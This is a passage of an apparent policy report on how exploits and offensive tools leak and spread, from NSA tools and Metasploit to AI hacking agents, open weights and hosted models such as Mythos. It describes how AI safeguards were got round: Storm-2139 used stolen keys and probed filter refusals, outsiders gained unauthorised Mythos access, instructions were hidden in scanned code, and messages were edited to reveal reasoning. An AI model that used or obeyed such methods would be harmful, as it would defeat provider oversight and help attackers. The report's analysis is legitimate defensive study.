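In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had most likely rebuilt an NSA tool from traffic recorded during an NSA attack, though it could not rule out a theft from a badly secured server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye had used a version of the tool, an Equation Group implant, since March 2016, first against a target in Hong Kong and then against a school or university in Belgium. It started five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared and about a year before they published the implant. Buckeye delivered the implant with its own exploit, which used two Windows flaws. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017 and the other only in March 2019,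 after Symantec had reported it.

Another security company, Check Point, found an earlier case in 2021 when it examined an exploit that it named Jian. The exploit gives an intruder who is already on a Windows computer full control of it. Researchers had attributed Jian to APT31, a group linked to China. Check Point found that APT31 had copied it from an Equation Group exploit in 2014 and used it from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2017. The copy was so close that APT31 must have had the original files, not just a recording of what they did. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin reported the flaw to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 had used an American exploit against an American target.

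Resale is the hardest route to prove. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only iPhone users from a particular area. By the end of the year, criminals working from China had put the whole kit on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited. Their version searched the phone for the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

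Google's researchers say they do not know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but that its path suggests an active market in second-hand exploits. Theft or capture could also explain it. The dates show how long an exploit can stay useful after a fix. The kit worked on iPhone software up to a version from December 2023. In January 2024 Apple fixed one of the main flaws the kit used, and Google first caught the exploit for that flaw in use thirteen months later. All three groups attacked people who had not updated their phones, as WannaCry had attacked offices that had not updated Windows.

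### Keep or disclose

When a US agency finds or buys an unknown software flaw, it is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. The agency notifies an office at the NSA, which tells the other interested agencies. These include the intelligence services and departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which have to consider the companies that use the software. If the agencies cannot agree, a board of their representatives votes. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tries to tell the software's maker within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year.

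The board weighs how many people use the software, how badly an attacker could hurt them, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much intelligence the exploit brings in. It does not see every flaw, because the rules exempt some that the government obtained under agreements with foreign partners or private sellers, and sellers have an interest in forbidding disclosure. The government told Congress that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 budget year, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier decision, but it did not say how many it kept.

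The case for keeping flaws secret starts with the intelligence they can provide. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years, and former officials told the Washington Post that the intelligence it brought in was extraordinary. Disclosing the flaw it exploited would not have stopped Russia or China from using exploits of their own. And if nobody else is likely to find a flaw, disclosing it does little to protect people.

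Opponents of secrecy answer that people in the agency's own country run the same software. Fortune (2017) quotes Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, who said on the day of the WannaCry attack that criminals, and not only security agencies, would exploit these flaws. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and asked governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them.

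Much of this depends on how often different people find the same flaw. Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders find and publish 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent, using flaws that researchers had reported in products such as browsers and phones. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is 25 per cent at RAND's rate (1 − 0.943⁵) and 56 per cent at a rate of 15 per cent (1 − 0.85⁵). The rate for an agency's best exploits is probably nearer RAND's, since those flaws are harder to find. But RAND could count only published discoveries, so its estimate would miss those made by groups such as Buckeye, which published nothing.

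Neither estimate includes theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked. An agency that has lost tools to insiders, unknown hackers and the targets of its own attacks should add the risk of losing more to the risk of rediscovery. The case for early disclosure looks strong to us when a flaw lets a worm spread through office networks worldwide. It is weaker when only a few foreign ministries use the affected product.

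### Fixing the flaws before the model spreads

Before a model's weights leak or a rival releases a similar model, software makers can fix the flaws the model would find, as the March 2017 patch did for a single exploit. No patch will stop the model itself from working once it has leaked.

Anthropic is trying to restrict access to a dual-use model on a large scale through Project Glasswing, a consortium that began with about 50 organisations and received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

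The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed, and it gave few details, citing the industry's custom of waiting up to 90 days before describing a flaw in public. The delay is reasonable for any one flaw, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the total. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

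The evidence is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. An outside security firm tries to reproduce each candidate flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the program. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write a fix. Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without the outside check, in many cases at their request.

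As of 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws, 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The patched share of reported flaws had risen from 6 to 12 per cent, but maintainers had still fixed fewer than one in fifty of the candidates. The number of candidates rose by almost 12,000 between early September and early November, so there is no sign yet that the model is running out of things to find.

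Other people's counts of fixes look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217, only 15 more than in September. That figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, rather than its dashboard of totals. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed that the two disagreed, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The ledger names a flaw only when that flaw's waiting period ends, so it probably lags behind the dashboard, where fixes rose by 208 over the same two months. Anthropic could settle the matter by explaining the gap.

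VulnCheck also treats some 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's finding that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of rediscovery.

The quality of the findings is harder to defend. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate includes bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November.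 Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

Attackers have so far exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the programme were succeeding, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks them.

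Too few people are available to check reports and write fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code patch it faster. Customers of Claude Security used a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by the same date. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. This removes a delay at Anthropic's end but gives more work to maintainers who were already short of time. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These may help more if the recipients use them to write patches and not just to send more reports.

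The backlog of unreported flaws is also dangerous because it could be stolen. Anthropic holds almost 33,000 candidate flaws that it has not reported to anyone. Many will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but in May the company already had 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting for disclosure. Anthropic keeps these flaws because it lacks reviewers, whereas the NSA chose to keep its own, but a thief could use either. The public ledger reveals little because it shows only a coded fingerprint of each finding until the maintainers have been told. The full reports need the same protection as the model's weights, and Anthropic can reduce the risk from a theft by reporting the worst flaws first.

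Users also have to install a patch. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and notes that many people may not have installed it yet. Its policy is to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, and still infected hundreds of thousands of computers that didn't have it.

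## Publishing a tool openly

Some owners of attack tools publish the code, expecting defenders to gain more from it than attackers. In doing so, they give up all later control over who uses it. People in security have argued for more than twenty years about whether defenders do gain more, with little evidence.

### Metasploit

The American security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit for free in 2003, with 11 exploits. Until then, a tester who had read about a flaw often had to find a stranger's exploit code, make sure it wasn't malicious, and rewrite it to suit the target. Metasploit gave exploits a common format. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the framework free. It also sells Metasploit Pro, which has more automation and better reporting.

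Metasploit separates the code that breaks in from the code that runs afterwards. If someone publishes a description of a flaw in a file server, for example, a programmer can write a module, a short program that lists the vulnerable versions and triggers the flaw. A user selects the module, enters the target's address and chooses a payload, which is the program that runs on the target after the break-in. Metasploit combines the module and payload, sends them to the target and manages the connection that comes back. Its best-known payload, Meterpreter, lets the user read files, collect passwords and move on to other machines.

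People can use a Metasploit module without understanding the flaw it exploits, because only its author needs to. In May 2017, the month of WannaCry, researchers rebuilt EternalBlue as a Metasploit module. Anyone who could enter a target's address could then use an exploit that the NSA had kept secret for years.

Metasploit is still popular. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), it ranks second among offensive tools, with more than 10 per cent of the command-and-control servers the company linked to such tools. Cobalt Strike had more than half. Recorded Future lists Meterpreter, a Metasploit payload, separately, so Metasploit's full share is probably larger. Cobalt Strike and Metasploit were closer in 2020, with 1,441 and 1,122 servers respectively, according to Sharma's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. These counts include servers run by honest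 testers.

Most of the top twenty tools in 2025 were wholly or partly open-source. But the top one was a commercial product that criminals had to crack or steal, so they must care about more than price.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of open release usually argue that defenders can test themselves with the tool, that software makers fix flaws faster under public pressure, and that attackers have equivalent tools anyway. Opponents reply that a free tool saves attackers work and lets less skilled people attack. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, set out both positions and found very little evidence for either.

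The benefit to testers is real but hard to measure. *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, a talk at the security conference HITB, argued that people who write detections learn a lot from the research that goes into these tools. For example, Litvak's employer, the Israeli company Intezer, searched for malware containing code from MemoryModule, a free library for running programs from memory. It found tools belonging to the North Korean group Lazarus that almost no security product had detected.

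But testing only helps if somebody acts on the results. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe recalls that whenever a company he worked for hired penetration testers, the testers reached their objectives "to an alarming degree". Saxe, who supports openness, takes this as a sign that defenders badly need better tools. It also suggests that years of free testing tools have not been enough.

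The claim about software makers comes from an older dispute, in which researchers published details of flaws because companies ignored private reports. Cyentia, a firm that analyses security data, treats publishing exploit code as a separate question, and thinks researchers and software makers now coordinate much better.

Public records contain too little information to test the claim directly. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found no record that gave the date someone reported the flaw to the software's maker, so nobody can calculate from these records how long the makers took to respond.

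The seventh volume of *Prioritization to Prediction* measures how quickly users install fixes. Cyentia did the research for Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. The volume covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses scans from nearly 500 organisations. In the first year, organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw if exploit code had appeared before the patch, and 53 days if the patch came first. Some of the extra ten days may be time spent waiting for the patch, but there is no sign that early exploit code made anyone install fixes faster.

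The claim that attackers have tools anyway is true of capable attackers. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4 per cent of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks first came to light because attackers were already exploiting them. In January 2026 about a third of those ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit, so the attackers must have written their own or bought them privately.

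Other attackers start later, when public code could help them. Of the flaws covered by VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited only 23.43 per cent on or before the day of publication. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports a higher share, with zero-days making up 97 of 138 exploited flaws. The shares probably differ because the 2023 analysis included only flaws disclosed that year, while VulnCheck also counts old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use.

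### Does public exploit code lead to attacks?

Most software flaws never get public exploit code, but when exploits are published, they often appear quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws over six years, or about 4 per cent. The median time to publication was two days, but a few very late exploits raised the mean to 91 days.

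More recent counts disagree widely. The security company Tenable found a public demonstration exploit for 2.6 per cent of the flaws issued between January 2024 and September 2025, or about 1,660. VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 flaws from 2025 alone. Its total includes AI-written code, much of which VulnCheck describes as non-functional or fake. Attackers had exploited only 1 per cent of that year's flaws by the end of December, so most of the published code cannot have led to a known attack.

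Attackers are still much more likely to exploit flaws that have public exploit code. In Kenna's data, 6.5 per cent of flaws had exploit code, 3.7 per cent showed signs of exploitation and 1.3 per cent had both. So 20 per cent of the flaws with public code showed signs of exploitation (1.3 ÷ 6.5), compared with 2.6 per cent of those without it (2.4 ÷ 93.5), a nearly eightfold difference. Among exploited flaws, those with public code also had almost 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

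These are correlations. A flaw that gives full control of a popular product attracts both researchers and criminals, so exploit code and attacks would tend to go together even if no criminal read the code. Kenna partly allowed for this by looking only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the difference in activity grew to almost 30 times. This restriction makes the flaws more alike, but it doesn't adjust for how many people use the software. Some of the recorded activity may also have come from testers running the published code.

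Kenna's most direct evidence is that when exploit code appeared before the patch, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier, measured from the date of the patch. The analysts considered whether early code might only have helped defenders notice attacks sooner, but rejected this because detection signatures arrived later when the code came first. They concluded that publishing exploit code before a patch harms defenders, and wrote that they had ruled out every other explanation.

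They don't seem to have ruled out slow patching as an explanation. If a software maker takes six months to fix a flaw, a researcher may publish code and a criminal may attack during those months, independently of each other. Because both happen before the patch, it looks as if early code brought early attacks. Measuring from the day the flaw became public would largely avoid this problem.

Errors in the data can also create a false link between published exploits and attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy discovered that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack, which accounted for 40 per cent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Anyone using those dates would have found that code and attacks coincided, because both dates came from the same event. After the correction, 36.4 per cent of exploited flaws had a dated public exploit, close to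 the 35 per cent implied by Kenna's older figures. In both sets of data, most exploited flaws had no known public code.

Exploit-prediction research doesn't settle whether publishing exploit code leads to more attacks. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open method for estimating the chance that attackers will use a flaw within a year of its disclosure. The current system estimates the chance for the next 30 days and is updated daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include public exploit code, the software's maker, the flaw's age and online mentions of it. Public code would improve the forecast even if it caused no attacks and only marked the flaws that criminals already wanted.

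The link between public exploit code and attacks also varies between companies. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Among the large American firms that later joined Project Glasswing, attackers exploited 2.39 per cent of flaws, and 4.61 per cent had public exploit code. Thousands of other vendors, from Samsung and Siemens to developers of website plugins, fell outside the study's main comparison groups. Slightly more of their flaws had public code, 4.75 per cent, but attackers exploited only 1.49 per cent. Other factors therefore also affect how often attackers exploit a vendor's flaws.

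Publishing working code before a fix exists probably helps attackers, though nobody has shown by how much, and the data don't show the faster repairs that were hoped for. The case against publishing after a patch is weaker, because defenders can then use the code to check whether the patch worked. Kenna still recommends waiting between releasing a patch and publishing the code. It praises Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for giving users an extra 30 days to install a patch before publishing full details.

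### Who uses the free tools

Intezer's 2020 study is the most systematic attempt to find out which attackers use open tools. Litvak compiled the code of dozens of free attack libraries and turned the results into patterns that would still match after small changes to the code. He then searched millions of malware samples for those patterns, as he explains in *The OST map*. The study covered 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020).

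The most widely adopted projects were libraries for hiding code in a computer's memory, followed by remote-access tools. Litvak sorted the attackers by skill. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that identified it. A more competent group, mostly criminals, adapted the tools to their own needs. The most skilled, often working for governments, built pieces of the tools into their own software.

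Governments sometimes use free tools even when they have better ones. Turla, a Russian espionage group, used Metasploit for two years as the first stage of its attacks. If a victim noticed, the group could withdraw, leaving only traces of a program that anybody might have used. Criminals have less money than governments and use free tools to save it.

The study shows that attackers at every level use published tools. It can't show how many attacks would have failed without them, because a group that lost access to a free library might write its own or buy one. Litvak had doubts about how beneficial the complete kits are, since they contain everything an intruder needs. He also found that attackers rarely adopted tools that took deeper understanding to use, even powerful ones, which suggests that skill limited what many of them could do.

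When attackers rely on well-known code, defenders can learn to recognise it, but this advantage is temporary. Trend Micro describes attackers who encrypt a popular tool without otherwise changing it, then load it with a small program of their own so that security software doesn't detect the familiar code.

### HexStrike AI and Villager

In 2025, developers began publishing tools in which a language model does much of the operator's work. HexStrike AI, which its developer released on GitHub, connects a model such as Claude or GPT to more than 150 existing security programs. The user describes the result they want in plain language, and the model chooses which programs to run and uses their output to choose the next step.

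Criminals took an interest in HexStrike AI almost at once. On 26 August 2025 Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use for remote access. Within days, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were claiming to have exploited the flaws with HexStrike AI, and that some were offering vulnerable machines for sale. The claimed attacks were unconfirmed. Attackers had also been exploiting the most serious flaw before Citrix announced it, so they did not need HexStrike AI to get started. The tool may have helped them work faster while thousands of companies had yet to install the fix.

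Villager was also published openly, with less visible effect. In July 2025 a Chinese group called Cyberspike uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. Villager combines DeepSeek's AI models with Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of testing tools. In September the security company Straiker reported about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that Villager could pass from testers to criminals, as Cobalt Strike had. Straiker identified no victims. The download count is a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems routinely copy everything on PyPI.

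A clearer case had appeared by 2026. Happe and colleagues report that someone used an open-source program of this type to autonomously hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

These programs differ from Metasploit in where their ability comes from. Metasploit can use only the modules somebody has written for it. HexStrike AI gets much of its ability from whichever model the user connects, so it improves when the model does. Cochise, a research tool for testing company networks, reportedly got results 16 to 25 times better after a new generation of models arrived around November 2025. Someone who publishes such a tool can't know what it will be able to do a year later.

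The developer of a hosted model can still refuse requests from HexStrike AI, but nobody can refuse them if the user connects an open-weight model running on a private machine.

### Open-weight models

Releasing a capable model's weights is the closest AI equivalent to publishing Metasploit. Saxe wrote about restrictions on Mythos, not weights in particular, but his argument applies to both. People raised the same fears about Metasploit, Kali Linux and fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program malformed input. Each time, he says, the argument that dual-use tools benefit defenders prevailed "because it was the correct one". He wants as many defenders as possible, including students and junior engineers, to have the best models, because somebody has to do the slow work of turning a model into a dependable defence.

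Saxe adds that AI has not produced a surge in successful attacks, which he would have expected by now if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence justified it.

The history is weaker evidence than Saxe suggests. Metasploit's survival shows that its defenders won the argument, but not that the tool did more good than harm. Seventeen years after Metasploit's release, Litvak found little evidence on that question. The absence of a surge is also hard to interpret because criminals did not have the strongest models. The restrictions Saxe opposes may have helped prevent one.

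The main reply is that a capable model replaces skill that Metasploit still required. A Metasploit user had to choose a suitable module, which didn't exist for most flaws, and know what to do after getting in. Happe and colleagues argue that earlier tools always had some limit on what they could do, what they could damage or who could operate them. An AI agent loosens all three limits at once. They compare building an agent to teaching students how to break into systems, and writing an exploit to handing over one key.

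*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of labour. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they have concentrated on rich victims or on widely used software. An agent can try thousands of obscure targets cheaply, and the attacker can still profit if nearly all the attempts fail. An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $10,000, the attacker makes money as long as more than one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. Small organisations that never justified a week of a skilled attacker's time would then become worth attacking. They are also among the least likely to notice an intrusion, so a rise in such attacks might take a long time to appear in any statistics.

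Open weights have advantages that hosted access cannot match. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending its code to anyone. No company or government can withdraw the model, as happened to Mythos 5 under US export controls, and no filter can block an investigation, as happened to Hugging Face. Happe and colleagues also worry about letting a few American and Chinese companies decide who may defend themselves.

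Project Glasswing gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of restricting access. Mosk compared the firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to other large non-Chinese firms. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4 per cent. Mosk calls this fall only suggestive, because just thirteen firms had access and few of the Chinese firms' flaws had recorded attacks within the period.

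The result fits the idea that defenders benefit from a head start, but the excluded firms did not get one, and their customers had to keep using software that nobody had checked with the model. Open release would have removed that inequality, but it would also have given the model to attackers.

As Zhuo and colleagues point out, a developer who releases weights cannot update the safeguards on copies other people hold, and a small amount of further training can remove the built-in ones. This is the strongest part of the argument against release. Zhuo and colleagues believe containment will eventually fail because models leak and others build equivalents, but they still don't recommend publishing AI agents trained to attack. They would confine these agents to monitored test networks and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

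Timing matters for weights as it does for exploit code, but it is harder to get right because there is no single patch to wait for. Defenders have to run the model and repair the flaws it finds, while attackers can use the same model to search for them. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the head start the project gave defenders had not been enough. On that evidence, a developer with a model as capable as Mythos should keep its weights private for now. The case for doing so will be much weaker once somebody releases an equivalent open-weight model, because keeping the weights private would then mainly inconvenience defenders. The best open-weight models are only some months behind.

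## Keeping the tool on the owner's servers

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still offer hosted access to the model. It can then see what customers do, cut them off, and change the model for all of them at once, none of which Fortra can do with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike.

### What hosting changes

The owner can look at what customers ask for. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for businesses, and Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over misuse of that service, describes how the company monitors it. Like Anthropic with Mythos, Microsoft stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff can review the ones its software flags.

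Both companies make exceptions. Microsoft lets approved customers turn the monitoring off. Anthropic lets some vetted security customers use Mythos 5.2 with no data retained, until it can offer a system that checks data held on the customer's own storage. These customers may have good reason to want privacy, since a security team's prompts can describe unpatched flaws in its employer's systems. But if someone stole a login from one of Anthropic's exempt customers, Anthropic would have no stored prompts to show what the thief had done.

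Owners can cut off access to a hosted model faster than they can stop licensed software from running. A customer loses access once the owner closes the account, with no equivalent of Cobalt Strike's 14-day grace period. Withdrawing the whole model is less precise because honest customers lose access too, as they did when Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline.

The owner can also correct the model on its own servers, whereas Microsoft had to rely on customers to install the EternalBlue patch. The owner may still choose to phase in a change. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Fable 5.1 stops customers from editing the messages that come before the model's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. The restriction applies only to new accounts, probably because existing customers had built software that edits those messages.

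### Weights, prompts and finished results

A developer takes the greatest risk when it gives a customer the model's weights. It then has to trust both the customer's intentions and the customer's security, since a thief could steal the weights from the customer's servers.

Direct prompting keeps the weights on the developer's servers and lets the customer type any request. Anthropic offers several tiers of this access. Anyone can use Fable with its filters on, vetted security teams can use the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, and a smaller group can use Mythos. The developer can refuse a request, but the customer can reword it and try again, and can save every answer. Anthropic says the riskiest behaviour occurs with direct prompting, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm.

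A developer exposes a model least by building it into a product that does one job and returns only the result, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into their products in this way. A repair tool's customer, for example, might receive suggested patches but have no way to ask the model for an exploit.

### A scan with Claude Security

Anthropic's product of this kind is Claude Security. Its scans began running on Mythos 5 in August 2026 and now use Mythos 5.2. An administrator at a company with a Claude Enterprise plan turns the product on, and a developer there then chooses a repository, which is a project's stored code, and starts a scan. Mythos reads the code and lists the flaws it finds, with the type of weakness, its severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix for each.

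To apply a fix, the developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses whichever models the company already has access to. If the company has not been vetted for Mythos, the developer applies the fix with a different model or with Fable and its filters. That developer can never send Mythos a prompt, even though Mythos did the difficult search. A person must approve each patch.

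This removes much of the risk of direct prompting, because a customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit or test different wordings against its filters. The findings are also less useful for training a rival model than a long record of Mythos's answers would be.

The findings are still sensitive, because a description of an unpatched flaw would help an attacker who had scanned somebody else's code. Anthropic describes the product as scanning code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to check from the code alone, since most companies' software includes open-source parts that anyone can download. An attacker who got a finding this way would still have to write the exploit, by hand or with another model, and would have run the search through a paying business account.

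Someone could also hide instructions to the model in the code it scans. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to check that Mythos stays within its task in the partners' products, but outsiders can't yet judge how well these measures work.

Claude Security can't replace direct access for everyone. A penetration tester often has to prove that an attack works, and a list of flaws and fixes doesn't do that. Some people will therefore need to prompt the model themselves, and other people can use their accounts to reach it.

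### Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report that broke the story two weeks later. According to Bloomberg, a small group in a private online forum used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group worked out the model's online address partly from details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. They had used Mythos regularly since that day, and Bloomberg's source said they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the group reportedly still had access.

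Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm that the outsiders had used Mythos, or for how long. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* adds that it was unclear which vendor was involved. The outcome of the investigation does not seem to be public.

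Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group almost certainly could use the model. Their use of it is less certain because the account comes from one anonymous person, who said they had not used it for cybersecurity. They reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. In September Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. That fits the source's account, though Anthropic can report only what it detected.

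In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), security practitioner Jake Williams argued that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have excellent detection of unusual use. This seems fair if Anthropic learned of the access from a journalist, as its statement suggests. A filter for harmful requests would miss people who made none, so Anthropic or the contractor would have had to notice strangers using an employee's login. Summer Fowler, another practitioner, recommended logins that expire quickly and records of which model each person used.

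David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so companies with Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also thought China must already have got in, but there is no public evidence of that.

Anthropic could end this leak by cancelling the login and moving the model to a new address. No report suggested that the weights had left its servers. But the outsiders would keep any answers they had saved, and if they had spent those two weeks looking for zero-days, they would still know about any they had found.

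### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

A business usually connects its software to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that the software sends with each request to identify the account. The keys in Microsoft's case have 52 random characters, so nobody can realistically guess one. But programmers leave keys in code they publish, and thieves write programs to find them. Anthropic describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys.

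In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images. It attributes the scheme to a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group stole keys from several customers, built a program with a simple menu for people who couldn't write their own code, and ran a relay that sent these users' requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The program also reported when Microsoft's filter had refused a request, which helped the group learn how to get around the filter.

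Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the group resold this access with detailed instructions. Its users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. This was not the kind of hacking done with Cobalt Strike, but someone could resell access to an exploit-writing model in the same way.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people, and a Virginia judge let it seize a website. When the court unsealed the filings in January, members of the group began guessing who the defendants were. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal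 investigations.

Hosting the models gave Microsoft a stronger legal position than a developer would have if its model weights leaked. Each request made with a stolen key accessed Microsoft's computers, so the company could sue under the main US computer-crime law without showing that anyone had attacked a third party. Microsoft also relied on a part of copyright law that forbids breaking a technical lock on protected software, even if no one makes a copy.

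An owner can end this sort of leak one key at a time, because a stolen key stops working once it is replaced. Cutting off the supply of newly stolen keys is harder, since it depends on how careful thousands of customers are. Microsoft also alleges that some defendants ran relays for other companies' models, so they had other models to turn to. The company says the seizure disrupted the group, but doesn't say how many stolen keys were in use before and after.

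A thief can do a lot of harm with a stolen key before anyone cancels it. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation. In another intrusion, the same criminals went from a developer's stolen login to full control of the victim's cloud account in about three hours. An owner would have to notice a stolen key within hours to stop an attack that fast.

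### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The new model can have many of the same abilities, though it isn't an exact copy, and whoever trained it has full control over it.

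Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Chinese AI companies get around this through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and resell the access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it with a new one.

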